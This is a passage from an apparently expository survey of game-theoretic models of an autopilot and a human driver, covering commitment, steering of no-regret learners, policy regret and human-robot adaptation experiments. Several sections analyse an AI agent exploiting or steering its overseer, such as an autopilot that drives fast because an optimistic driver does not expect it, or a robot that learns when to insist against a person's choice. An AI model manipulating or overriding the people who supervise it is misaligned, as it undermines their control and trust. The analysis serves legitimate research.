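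Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2023), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, later found an exact polynomial-time algorithm for part of the last case. The algorithm requires that the trip have a limited length and that the leader and follower take turns, so that only one of them acts in each state. The leader recommends an action to the follower only when the follower's turn comes, and a follower who ignores a recommendation gets no more of them. An autopilot and driver take turns if the autopilot proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the driver to accept or override it. However, the result assumes that the two players agree on the transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards, so it doesn't directly cover a driver who misjudges the risk of an accident.

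Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier efficient algorithm for a follower whose only choice is to stay or quit. Such a follower would correspond to a driver who can switch the autopilot off for good but never overrides a single action. Even with this driver, the autopilot's best policy may depend on history.

Commitment may help less in ordinary cases than in these examples. When Letchford and colleagues generated random games, most of the leader's gain came from choosing among equilibria, and committing to a strategy outside the best equilibrium added little. The benefit also fell as the number of actions grew.

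### Planning for an optimistic driver with unknown beliefs

Drivers rarely know an autopilot's whole policy, but they can see what it is doing now. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) uses this idea to model a "centaur", a human and an AI system acting as one decision maker. At each step, the AI agent proposes an action, and the human either lets it go ahead or overrides it at a cost c. The human's beliefs and c are both unknown to the AI agent.

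The human in their simulations is optimistic. They assume that after this one action the machine will do exactly what they themselves would do. Let V(s) be the reward they expect from state s if everything goes their way, and Q(s, a) the reward they expect if action a goes ahead now and everything afterwards goes their way. They override when

V(s) − Q(s, a) > c

This rule doesn't depend on the autopilot's later behaviour, so the difficulty with working backwards disappears. If the autopilot knows the driver's beliefs and cost function, it can treat the driver as part of the environment, as if their behaviour followed a fixed rule, and solve an ordinary MDP.

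Optimism makes the driver easy to exploit. In the example with the fast and moderate speeds, an optimistic driver behind the lorry expects moderate driving after the overtake and allows it. Once on open road, the autopilot drives fast. The driver thinks allowing this loses them 8 − 4 = 4, which is less than the 5 they would lose by taking over, so they allow that too. The autopilot earns 10 on every trip, more than it could with the best commitment, because the driver never expects the fast driving. A real driver would probably learn to expect it after a few weeks, and the rule would then no longer describe them.

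If the driver's beliefs and the cost of overriding, c, are unknown, Çelikok and colleagues treat them as a hidden part of the state. The problem is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision maker can't see part of the state and has to act on probabilities. The autopilot keeps a weighted list of candidate drivers and updates the weights after every response. Suppose it thinks c is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and it proposes an action that the driver considers 0.2 worse than their own choice. The driver will override only if c is 0.1, so the autopilot learns from the response whether c is 0.1. Because every proposal can reveal something about the driver, risking an override early on can be worthwhile.

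The autopilot chooses its proposals by tree search. It repeatedly draws a candidate driver from the list and simulates what would follow from different proposals, then picks the proposal with the best average result. Working out how each candidate responds takes a lot of computing, but Çelikok and colleagues do most of it in advance.

One of their tests concerns a person who wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to a doughnut shop when the car passes too close. They model this with hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). With k = 7.5, the value in the main runs, a doughnut one step away has 3.6 times the weight of a vegan meal four steps away. When both are ten steps further away, the ratio is only about 1.3. A person who likes the vegan meal twice as much as the doughnut therefore prefers the meal from a distance but changes their mind near the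 doughnut shop.

The results depended on the penalty for overriding. With a penalty of up to 0.2, the simulated person took over whenever they disagreed and ended up at the doughnut shop. At 0.4 or above, the autopilot could take the direct route whatever the person wanted. Between those values, the person refused the direct route near the doughnuts but accepted a detour two steps longer that avoided them. The autopilot tried the direct route at first, was overridden, and switched to the detour in later trips.

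Çelikok and colleagues also reused the food-and-shelter grid, with a human who believes that diagonal moves always fail when in fact they fail one time in ten. The AI agent identified the human's beliefs within about ten steps, and the pair did better than either the human alone or a naive AI agent. When instead the human was right and the AI agent was wrong, the agent learned from the overrides to act much as the human would have.

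In all of these tests, the simulated humans follow the optimistic rule that the planner assumes, so the results don't show what happens when a driver reasons differently.

Overrides are harder to avoid if neither side can see the whole state. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that collects rock samples and can check their quality from a distance. The machine's model correctly treats the sensor as reliable, but the human thinks it is nearly useless. After a good reading, the machine assigns a high probability to the rock being good, but the human still doubts it and overrides the machine. The machine could repeat the measurement until the human was convinced, but this could take longer than driving up to every rock.

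### A driver too skilled to learn from

So far the autopilot has known the road and the reward. If it has to learn the reward from experience, a driver who always responds perfectly can make learning harder. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the curse of expertise. For example, if an autopilot makes aggressive lane changes and the driver avoids a collision every time, the autopilot gets no evidence that the lane changes were bad.

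In the worst case, the reward depends linearly on d unknown numbers. Nearly every action the autopilot tries gives the same mediocre reward because the driver compensates for it, and only actions close to the right one do better. To bring average regret down to ε, the autopilot needs at least about (1/ε)^((d−2)/2) rounds. For d = 22 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁰ rounds, ignoring constants. If the driver let the autopilot control both its own actions and the driver's while it learned, about 50,000 rounds would be enough.

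A faster computer wouldn't help, because the autopilot lacks information. But an expert driver can speed up learning. If the driver finishes whatever the autopilot leaves undone, the autopilot can watch and copy the driver. Zhao and colleagues show that its total regret then grows only as the square of log T.

### Retraining on the driver's response

A designer with no model of how the driver responds can still retrain the autopilot each time the driver has settled into new habits. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced this approach in 2023 as performative reinforcement learning, and Rank and colleagues later extended it to drivers who adjust gradually.

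Retraining converges only if the driver doesn't react too strongly. When the autopilot's policy changes, the rewards and transition probabilities it faces must change by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This multiple, the driver's sensitivity, must be small compared with λ, the weight of a regulariser that keeps each new policy from swinging to an extreme.

Suppose the autopilot's policy is a single number x, the share of opportunities at which it tries to overtake. An attempt gains 0.6 if the driver allows it and loses 0.4 if they override it, so when the driver allows a share y of attempts, the average gain per attempt is y − 0.4. The driver responds to the policy according to the rule y = 1 − 0.8x, where 0.8 is the sensitivity. They allow nearly every attempt by an autopilot that rarely tries to overtake, but only 20% of attempts by one that always tries.

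Retraining treats y as fixed and maximises x · (y − 0.4) − λx²/2. The solution is x = (y − 0.4)/λ, or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if that falls outside the range. With λ = 1 and a start at x = 0, the next four policies are 0.6, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.20, and the sequence converges to 0.33. Each round multiplies the distance from that value by 0.8, the ratio of the sensitivity to λ. With λ = 0.4 the ratio is 2, and the policy never settles. The autopilot alternates between overtaking at every opportunity, which annoys the driver, and not overtaking at all, which restores the driver's patience.

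The convergence proofs for full MDPs need a far larger weight, about a billion for the road with 100 states. Even in the small example, with λ = 10 the autopilot tries only 6% of overtakes and gains 0.03 per opportunity.

Without a regulariser, the only stable policy in the example is x = 0.75. The driver then allows 40% of attempts, and the autopilot gains nothing overall from attempting to overtake. The best policy is x = 0.375, which gains 0.11 per opportunity. Retraining would move away from this policy even if it started there, because the driver would be allowing 70% of attempts, and an autopilot that treated that rate as fixed would try to overtake at every opportunity.

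## A driver who keeps learning by a known rule

Suppose the driver adjusts after every trip by a fixed rule that the designer knows exactly. The autopilot can then predict what the driver will do after any sequence of trips, so it has nothing left to learn and only has to compute a plan.

Even if the autopilot knows the driver's learning rule, its best policy can be hard to compute. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) proves that finding the best reply to a known strategy can be NP-hard, even if the strategy has a short description and runs quickly. But that proof can use strategies designed to encode a hard problem. A simple learning rule might be easier to plan against, and the best-studied one is Hedge.

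### How a Hedge driver learns

We can isolate the learning by leaving out the road, so that each trip consists of one choice by the autopilot and one by the driver. A Hedge driver scores each action by the total payoff it would have earned so far, given what the autopilot did. As in the ExpRestart example with entropy, the probability of each action on the next trip is proportional to e^(η · score), where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, an action that leads another by 10 points is 2.7 times as likely, and one that leads by 50 points is 148 times as likely.

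With a suitable η, Hedge guarantees the driver low external regret. It doesn't stop the autopilot from steering the driver, as an example with three driver actions shows. Each cell gives the driver's payoff first and the autopilot's second:

| | Driver grips the wheel | Driver watches | Driver drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting autopilot | 1, 0.6 | 0.75, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Quiet autopilot | 0, 0.6 | 0.75, 1 | 1, 0 |

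If the autopilot commits to alerting on a random quarter of trips, a driver who best-responds will watch, and the autopilot earns 0.75 per trip, the most any commitment can earn.

Suppose there are 1,200 trips and the driver always takes the action with the highest score. The autopilot alerts on the first 300 trips and is quiet on the other 900. After the alerts, gripping has 300 points, watching has 225 and drifting has none. Each quiet trip then adds 0.75 to watching and 1 to drifting. Watching overtakes gripping after 100 quiet trips, and drifting catches up with watching only at the end. The autopilot earns 0.6 per trip on the first 400 trips and 1 per trip on the other 800, for a total of 1,040, or an average of 0.87. A Hedge driver with η = 0.1 switches less sharply, but the same plan still earns about 990, compared with 900 for the best commitment.

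Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that the gain from steering can grow in proportion to the number of trips.

### From a salesman's tour to a driver's scores

The plan above is easy to find, but *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that finding good plans is computationally hard in general. The theorem covers T trips, at most T^β actions on each side, and a driver with learning rate η = T^(−(1−α)), for any constants α and β above 0 and up to 1. Unless P = NP, there is a positive constant c such that no algorithm running in time polynomial in T can always find a sequence of autopilot actions whose total reward is within cT of the best, ignoring terms that grow more slowly than T. The average shortfall per trip therefore doesn't shrink as the number of trips grows. The theorem doesn't assume that learning parity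 with noise is hard.

The proof is a reduction from the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Guaranteeing a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2. Assos and colleagues give each leg of length 1 a value of 2 and each leg of length 2 a value of 1, then look for the tour with the highest total value.

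Each autopilot action is a leg from one city to another. The driver can choose any of the same legs or a warning. Each city has two warnings, one about arrivals and one about departures. If the driver chooses the leg from Paris to Lyon, the autopilot earns that leg's value by choosing the same leg or any leg that leaves Lyon. If the driver chooses a warning, the autopilot earns nothing.

The driver's scores record the tour. Apart from one special leg that starts with a high score, a leg gains a point whenever the autopilot plays it, and the driver adopts it only after about k plays. Each city's warning starts about k points below zero and gains two points whenever the autopilot arrives at or leaves that city. If the autopilot uses a city much more than k times, that city's warning will have the highest score. Playing a leg never lowers a warning's score, so from then on the autopilot earns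 almost nothing.

A good plan therefore follows a tour and plays each leg about k times, staying one leg ahead of the driver. While the driver is on Paris to Lyon, the autopilot plays Lyon to Nice until the driver switches to that leg too. The total reward is about k times the value of the tour. Assos and colleagues show that any sequence with a high reward, however irregular, contains enough of a tour that its reward is at most about k times the value of a real tour. An efficient planner could therefore be used to estimate the value of the best tour more accurately than any efficient method can if P ≠ NP.

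This version gives the driver some scores before the first trip. Assos and colleagues let the scores start at zero by adding an idle action. The autopilot has to play this action for most of the trips, which builds up the same scores.

The gap in the theorem is small because the gap for the travelling salesman problem is small. With the starting scores in place, the proof rules out an efficient algorithm that guarantees about 99.9% of the best reward, but not one that guarantees 99%.

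### Weaker and stronger versions

An earlier hardness result had a much smaller gap. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, considered a driver who always takes the action with the highest score, a rule called fictitious play. They started from the problem of deciding whether a map has a route that visits every city exactly once and returns to the start. For n cities, the game lasts n + 1 rounds, and the autopilot can earn n + 1 if the route exists and at most n if it doesn't. The proof therefore left open whether an efficient planner could come within one or two units of the best total. Unlike Hedge, fictitious play can switch actions abruptly and doesn't guarantee the driver low regret.

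*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) strengthens the result for a driver who always picks the action that would have done best so far. Even in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is NP-hard to find a plan within any constant factor of the best, or within T^α for any α below 1.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem in two ways. The autopilot may randomise on every trip, and the driver may use any fixed deterministic rule, such as Hedge, that gives little probability to actions whose scores are far behind the best. The gap that counts as far behind must grow slowly enough with T.

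Their proof also has a different starting point, which we can picture as training the driver's habits. For each habit, the autopilot has one action that trains it and another that uses it. After a setup phase, every habit has a score of, say, −100. Training one habit for 150 rounds raises its score to 50, the highest of all. The autopilot then gets a reward of about 1 each time it uses the habit, but each use lowers the score by 1, so the habit lasts about 50 rounds.

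Some pairs of habits conflict, and the driver has an alarm for each conflicting pair. The alarm starts at −150 and gains a point each time the autopilot trains either habit. Fully training one habit brings the alarm to 0, which is harmless. Fully training both brings it to 150, and the driver then responds to the alarm instead of the habits. The autopilot can reset the alarm only by repeating the long setup phase, so the best plan is to train the largest set of habits in which no two conflict. Finding that set is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

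Randomising doesn't avoid the alarms, because half a round of training adds half a point. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show how to extract from any plan, randomised or not, a conflict-free set whose size limits the plan's reward. Their bounds imply that no efficient method can guarantee even 30% of the best reward in these games.

Both proofs use worst-case games that get larger as the number of trips grows. The payoffs also have to be exact, because small errors add up in the scores over many trips. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random noise in the payoffs would make efficient planning possible.

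### A slow learner can still be hard to steer

A Hedge driver with a low learning rate η changes gradually. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the driver's action probabilities change by at most η in total from one trip to the next. The theorem applies even at η = T^(−0.99), yet efficient algorithms such as ExpDRBias achieve sublinear external regret against drivers who change this slowly.

The two results are consistent because external regret is calculated with the driver's behaviour on each trip held fixed. An autopilot that knows the driver's rule can keep that regret at or below zero by choosing the best action for each trip considered separately.

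In the example with the gripping driver, this autopilot would always stay quiet, and the driver would soon drift on nearly every trip. At η = 0.1, the autopilot would earn about 30 over 1,200 trips, while the steering plan earns about 990. The hardness theorem compares the autopilot with the best sequence of actions it could have played, taking into account what the driver would have learned from that sequence.

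The amount the driver can change over all the trips matters more here than the change in a single trip. That total depends on ηT, which equals T^0.01 when η = T^(−0.99). The theorem applies because T^0.01 grows without limit, but it reaches 10 only when T is 10¹⁰⁰. Over any realistic number of trips, a driver this slow would hardly change. If η = 0, the driver never changes and the problem is easy again.

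An autopilot that can't find the best plan for steering the driver's learning can still repeat the best commitment. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that any driver with low regret will then settle on the best response, as long as that response is unique. In the example, alerting slightly more often than one trip in four makes the best response unique and gives the autopilot a long-run reward of nearly 0.75 per trip. The hardness results concern the extra reward from steering, which could raise the total to about 0.87 per trip.

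### When both want the same thing

In these proofs, the driver and the autopilot have different payoffs. A warning about a city can be the driver's best action even though it gives the autopilot no reward. Radanovic and colleagues assume a shared reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to their driver, even on a road with only one state.

The autopilot's best policy is easy to compute when there is only one state and the driver and autopilot share a payoff. The derivation below resembles a calculation that Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis made for zero-sum games, but it is not from the published papers.

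Let r(a, b) be the shared payoff, between 0 and 1, and let (a*, b*) be the best joint action, with payoff r*. The autopilot plays a* on every trip. After t trips, the driver's score for action b is t · r(a*, b). Write

Z(t) = Σ e^(η · t · r(a*, b))

where the sum runs over the driver's n actions. The expected payoff on the next trip is the average of r(a*, b) under the driver's current probabilities, which equals the rate of change of ln Z(t) divided by η. Adding this up over T trips gives [ln Z(T) − ln Z(0)] / η, with an error of at most 1 because trips come in whole numbers. At the start every term of the sum is 1, so Z(0) = n. At the end the term for b* alone is e^(η · T · r*), so Z(T) is at least that large. Therefore

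total payoff ≥ T · r* − (ln n)/η − 1

No plan can achieve a total reward above T · r*, so repeating a* loses at most about (ln n)/η compared with the best steering. With n = 10 and η = 0.01, the loss is at most about 230 over 10,000 trips. In the worst case, where b* yields 1 and the other nine actions yield 0, the driver chooses b* on 10% of trips at first, on half after 220 trips and on 99% after about 680.

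When the autopilot and driver share payoffs, the autopilot only has to find the largest number in the payoff table, so it doesn't need to know η. At the learning rates in the hardness theorem, the loss is T^(1−α) · ln n, which grows more slowly than T. Shared payoffs can therefore make a Hedge driver easy to steer even if the same driver would be hard to steer with differing payoffs.

This calculation doesn't settle the problem for a road with many states. It would carry over if the driver could score every complete policy after each trip. For 100 states and two driver actions, ln n is then about 69, and the loss at η = 0.01 is about 6,900 trips' worth of reward. But a person is more likely to learn separately about each situation. A driver who overrides every overtake never sees how well the trip would have gone after passing the lorry, and so may never learn to allow one. The value of allowing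 an overtake also depends on what the driver will do later, which is still changing.

Finding a good joint strategy can be hard even when the players share a payoff. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* shows that, in a broader class of two-player games with chance events and a common payoff, deciding whether any joint strategy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-complete. This result doesn't establish how hard it is to plan for a driver who learns state by state.

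### Learners that are easier to plan for

The problem is also easy in zero-sum games if the driver has low regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that an autopilot that best-responds to the driver's current probabilities on each trip, without looking ahead, falls short of the best plan by at most the driver's regret bound. For a Hedge driver with ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen learning rate, that shortfall is at most about 107 over 10,000 trips. Looking ahead gains little because the driver's regret limits how far any plan can exceed what the autopilot could guarantee against a perfect opponent, as *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) explains. But real drivers and autopilots probably have interests that are neither fully shared nor exactly opposed, and the hardness results apply to those cases.

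A short list of autopilot actions helps more. If the autopilot can only be quiet or alerting, a Hedge driver's scores depend only on how many trips of each kind there have been. Over 1,200 trips, the autopilot can face about 720,000 combinations of counts. Backward induction through them finds the best plan, because the counts contain everything the driver remembers. For any fixed number of actions, the method is polynomial in the number of trips, T, but five actions and 10,000 trips give nearly 10¹⁸ combinations. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman ask whether some algorithm could be exponential only in the driver's or the autopilot's number of actions, whichever is smaller, and otherwise polynomial.

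Guo and Mu worked out the best play against Hedge in zero-sum games with two actions on each side, in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023). Masoumian and Wright gave an efficient algorithm for playing against a learner with a small, bounded memory. Other researchers have found efficient plans for particular games, including auctions, contracts and persuasion. In one auction model, a seller can extract nearly all the value of the goods from a buyer who learns by a rule like Hedge.

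A more careful driver would be easier to plan for because the autopilot would gain less from steering their behavior. Such a driver has low swap regret, which means they couldn't have done much better by replacing one of their actions with another every time they used it. The driver in the gripping example isn't this careful. They have no external regret, because no single action used on every trip would have beaten their total payoff of 900. But their swap regret is 200, because they watched on 800 quiet trips for a payoff of 0.75 each, and drifting on those trips would have given them 1 each.

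Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that against a driver with low swap regret, no plan can beat repeating the best commitment by more than a sublinear amount. Repeating it is therefore nearly optimal, and the commitment is easy to compute.

### If the driver's payoffs are unknown

The learning rule is less useful when the driver's preferences are unknown. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli found games in which learning the best policy to commit to takes exponentially many rounds against some low-regret learners that judge each action by its whole record, but only polynomially many against learners with low swap regret. A driver who judges actions this way and has a long record is slow to reveal a preference, because new trips have to outweigh hundreds of earlier ones before the driver's behaviour changes.

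*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) avoids this problem by looking for a commitment that is approximately the best among similar ones. The autopilot makes small changes to its past behaviour and observes how the driver gradually adapts. The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, so the method works best when a rough answer is enough. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the autopilot receives advice about the driver's learning algorithm and uses it to approximate the best commitment efficiently.

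## A driver with a short memory or a few mental states

A Hedge driver's scores reflect every trip so far, and with many actions there are too many possible scores to plan over. Some drivers may react to much less, such as the last trip or two, or how much they currently trust the autopilot. The usual remedy is to include whatever the driver reacts to in the state of the MDP. The driver's behaviour then depends only on this larger state, so the designer can treat the driver as part of the environment, as with a stationary driver.

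### Adding the last few trips to the state

Suppose the driver's policy depends on the autopilot's policies from the last m trips, and the designer knows how. Each trip is then one step of the larger MDP. The state is the list of those m policies, the action is the autopilot's policy for the next trip, and the reward is the total reward from that trip.

Take the quiet and alerting autopilots with m = 1. The driver watches the road if the previous trip had alerts and drifts if it didn't:

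| Previous trip | Driver now | Reward if quiet now | Reward if alerting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting | watches | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Quiet | drifts | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Staying quiet earns more on the current trip in both rows, but it puts the next trip in the bottom row. The three basic loops a plan can repeat are always staying quiet, which earns 0.5 a trip, alternating, which earns 0.7, and always alerting, which earns 0.8. Every longer plan is a mixture of these loops, so the autopilot should always alert.

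A driver with a slightly longer memory might watch whenever either of the last two trips had alerts. The autopilot can then alert on every other trip without the driver ever drifting, and it earns 0.9 a trip, more than it could with any fixed policy. Policy regret compares the autopilot only with fixed policies, so an autopilot with no policy regret could still miss this plan.

The drawback is the size of the larger MDP. With K policies to choose from and a memory of m trips, there are Kᵐ possible lists. Twenty driving styles give 8,000 lists for a memory of three trips and about 10¹³ for ten. A road with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, so if the autopilot can use any of them, even a memory of one trip gives about 10³⁰ lists.

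A summary of the driver's recent trips can be much shorter than the full list. For a driver who watches as long as at least one of the last ten trips had alerts, there are 1,024 possible sequences of quiet and alerting trips. But only the number of trips since the last alert matters, and it has 11 possible values if ten or more counts as one value.

The driver may react to the autopilot's recent actions within a trip rather than to its whole policy. If the driver remembers the last k actions, the number of states grows by a factor of Aᵏ, where A is the number of actions the autopilot can choose from. With two actions and a memory of three steps, a problem with 100 states grows to 800.

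### Learning how the driver reacts

If the designer doesn't know how the driver reacts, the autopilot has to learn this by driving. Thanh Nguyen-Tang and Raman Arora worked out when such learning is possible in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*. Their autopilot doesn't initially know the transition probabilities, and it sees the driver's actions but not the driver's policy. The driver sees the autopilot's policy before each trip, so m includes the current trip, and the driver in the example with the single previous trip has m = 2.

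For S states, A autopilot actions and H steps per trip, they proved the following about policy regret over T trips, ignoring constants:

| What the driver reacts to | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| All trips so far | at least T in the worst case |
| The last m trips, by a rule that can change | at least √(T · (SA)ᴴ) in the worst case |
| The last m trips, by a fixed rule | at least the smaller of T and A^(HS) in the worst case |
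| The last m trips, by a fixed and consistent rule | at most of order √T |

The first result is that a driver can hold the first trip against the autopilot forever. This extends to roads what Arora, Dekel and Tewari had shown for single choices.

The second result holds even if the driver ignores the autopilot. As with the driver who tossed coins to decide what each lane meant, the autopilot can't tell in time which policy the driver is using. With 90 states, two autopilot actions and about 30 driver policies, the average regret becomes small only after about a billion trips.

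A fixed rule for how the driver adapts is not enough either, because the driver may respond completely differently to two nearly identical policies. For example, a driver might watch the road only if the autopilot follows one particular policy, and stop paying attention under all the others. To find that policy, the autopilot has to try its policies one at a time. Even if it saw the driver's whole policy after each trip, it would learn nothing about how the driver would respond to a policy it hadn't tried.

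Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore require the driver to be consistent. If two autopilot policies do the same thing in some state at some step, the driver must respond the same way there, whatever the policies do elsewhere. If the driver remembers the last m policies, the condition applies to sequences of m policies. On a road with 100 states, two actions and 30 steps per trip, the autopilot has 2³⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies. If m = 1 and the driver is consistent, the autopilot has to learn only 6,000 responses, one for each combination of state, step and action.

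One argument is that a driver who pursues their own interests would be consistent, since arbitrary reactions gain the driver nothing. But a driver who looks ahead can still be inconsistent. For example, the driver who feared fast driving blocked or allowed the same overtake depending on how fast the autopilot would drive afterwards. Attention can also carry over, so an alert at a junction can keep the driver awake on the next stretch of road.

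For m = 1, one algorithm estimates the highest reward each policy could plausibly earn given the data so far, and uses the policy with the highest estimate. If the policy earns less than that, the new data lower its estimate. For longer memories, switching policies wastes trips because the driver needs m − 1 of them to get used to each new policy. A second algorithm therefore keeps each policy for a long run of trips, ignores the data from the first m − 1, and gradually eliminates policies that do badly.

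The second algorithm's guarantee also depends on how rare the rarest situations are. If a policy brings the car to some junction on only one trip in 10,000, the bound is 100 times larger than if it did so on every trip. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable but could not prove it.

### Too little data or too much computing

These results are about data. Nguyen-Tang and Arora acknowledge that some steps of their algorithms are computationally inefficient, because they must search the whole list of policies to find the most promising one. They leave open whether efficient algorithms exist.

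For a consistent driver with m = 1, this search seems unnecessary. If the autopilot's policies are deterministic, the driver's response in each state depends only on the autopilot's action there. Averaging over that response gives one table of transition probabilities for all autopilot policies. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, which the autopilot can learn and solve by standard methods without studying the driver separately. For longer memories, the same averaging can be used to find the best fixed policy if the driver's rule is known, because a driver who has adjusted to a fixed policy also responds only to the action in each state.

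The best policies for the password driver and the driver who looks ahead are hard to find for different reasons. For the password driver, the only obstacle is a lack of data, because the best policy is obvious once the password is known. The driver who looks ahead and best-responds to the announced policy also has m = 1, but finding the best commitment can be NP-hard even if the designer knows everything about this driver.

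Data can be a serious limit even for a consistent driver. In the worst case, regret in an unknown MDP must grow at least as fast as √(H³ · S · A · T). Ignoring constants, on the road with 100 states and 30 steps, it would take about 600,000 trips for average regret to fall to a tenth of the largest possible reward. No individual drives that much, so the autopilot would have to start with a good model or learn from many similar drivers.

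Later work relaxes some of the restrictions. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) extends the √T rate to large problems where experience with some policies reveals enough about others. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same rate when the autopilot can't see the whole state, provided its observations over a few steps reveal enough about it. It also replaces exact consistency with a smoothness condition, which requires the driver to respond similarly to similar autopilot policies.

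Arora also covers a driver whose memory fades gradually instead of stopping after m trips. The driver's habit is a running average that keeps a share γ of its old value after each trip and takes the rest from the autopilot's latest policy. When the autopilot changes policy, the algorithm discards roughly the first log(2T)/(1 − γ) trips while the driver adjusts. With T = 10,000 trips in total, that is about 100 trips at γ = 0.9 and about 990 at γ = 0.99. A driver whose attention fades over months is therefore learnable in principle, but the autopilot can try only a few policies.

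### When the autopilot can't see the driver's state of mind

Trust and attention are harder to add to the state than past trips, because the autopilot can't observe them directly. The problem becomes a POMDP, as it did for a driver with unknown beliefs. Arora notes that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even if all the probabilities in the model are known. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It contains NP, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every POMDP.

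The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. The autopilot needs one decision for each state in an ordinary MDP, but in a POMDP it may need a separate decision for each history, because two histories that bring the car to the same place can give different evidence about the driver. With two autopilot actions and two possible driver responses per step, there are about a trillion histories after 20 steps.

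The history matters only through the belief it gives the autopilot about the driver's mental state. If the driver is always either attentive or inattentive, that belief is a single number, the probability that the driver is attentive. Rounding it to the nearest hundredth gives 101 possible beliefs for each road state, and the designer can then approximate the problem as an ordinary MDP and solve that. But the number of beliefs grows quickly with the number of mental states. With the same rounding, three mental states give 5,151 beliefs for each road state, and six give about 97 million.

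### A robot that learns when to insist

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues built a model of a person with few enough mental states that the model can be solved, and tested it on people. In their bounded-memory adaptation model, a person has a current way of doing the task, called a mode, and infers the robot's mode from its last k actions. If the two modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table, where one mode is to turn it clockwise and another anticlockwise.

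The robot cannot directly observe α or the person's mode, so it estimates both. Suppose it starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for α as equally likely. If the robot clearly pursues one goal and the person clearly insists on another, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results to sum to 1. Its average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the person insists again, the estimate falls to 0.17.

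In the experiment, people used a joystick to guide a robotic arm towards one of two bottles on a table. Each person chose which bottle to pick up first, and Nikolaidis and colleagues then set the robot's reward to 10 for that bottle and 11 for the other. Since only the robot's actions moved the arm, a robot rewarded only for the bottles would have ignored the joystick. The reward therefore included a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which the robot and the person disagreed.

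With these numbers, the robot should insist if the person has α = 0.5, because that person gives way after two steps on average and the robot loses 0.64 to gain 1. If the person never gives way, the robot loses 0.96 over three steps of disagreement and 1.28 over four, so it should insist only if it is already within about three steps of the better bottle. In simulations, the robot sometimes reached the better bottle with a completely stubborn user. The user had started by moving straight ahead, which was consistent with either goal, and the robot was nearly there by the time it recognised the stubbornness.

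The problem had 520 states, made up of 52 combinations of arm position and recent action, two modes and five values of α. Nikolaidis and colleagues used a memory of one step because most people who changed their minds did so in response to the robot's previous action. They computed the policy with SARSOP, an approximate method that concentrates on beliefs a good plan is likely to reach. They say this approach can handle hundreds of thousands of states. With three actions, a memory of ten steps would multiply the number of arm positions by about 59,000, so they suggest describing longer histories by a few features.

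The 51 participants each worked with one of three robots, doing the task three times:

- The fixed robot always went to the better bottle. It earned the most, but people trusted it less than the planning robot.
- The compliant robot helped people reach whichever bottle they wanted. Fifteen of its 17 users chose their original, worse bottle every time.
- The planning robot used the adaptation model. Nine of its 16 users guided it to the better bottle on the last attempt, and 12 did so at least once.

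Trust in the planning robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was not significantly different from trust in the compliant one. With 16 or 17 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants also had little reason to care which bottle came first. A driver who thinks the autopilot is about to make a dangerous mistake would probably give way less often than they did.

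*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern for joint manipulation and for a person and a robot moving around each other. Teams performed better when the robot planned for human adaptation than when it only adapted to the person, and people's trust in the robot was comparable. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025) still cite the model as a guide to mutual adaptation in their review of the field, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*.

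### Alerts that wear out

Adaptability stays constant in that model, but the autopilot's behaviour can change how much the driver heeds it. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, give the example of a driver who gets a collision warning every day when parking in their own garage. The driver learns to ignore the warnings, including those that matter.

Their model represents engagement as a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability that the person follows a piece of advice. Advice is always correct, so a person who follows it makes the right decision. Engagement changes at a rate η:

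- If the person would have been right without the advice, θ falls to θ(1 − η).
- If the advice prevents a mistake, or the person makes a mistake with or without advice, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η.
- If the person is right and there was no advice, θ stays the same.

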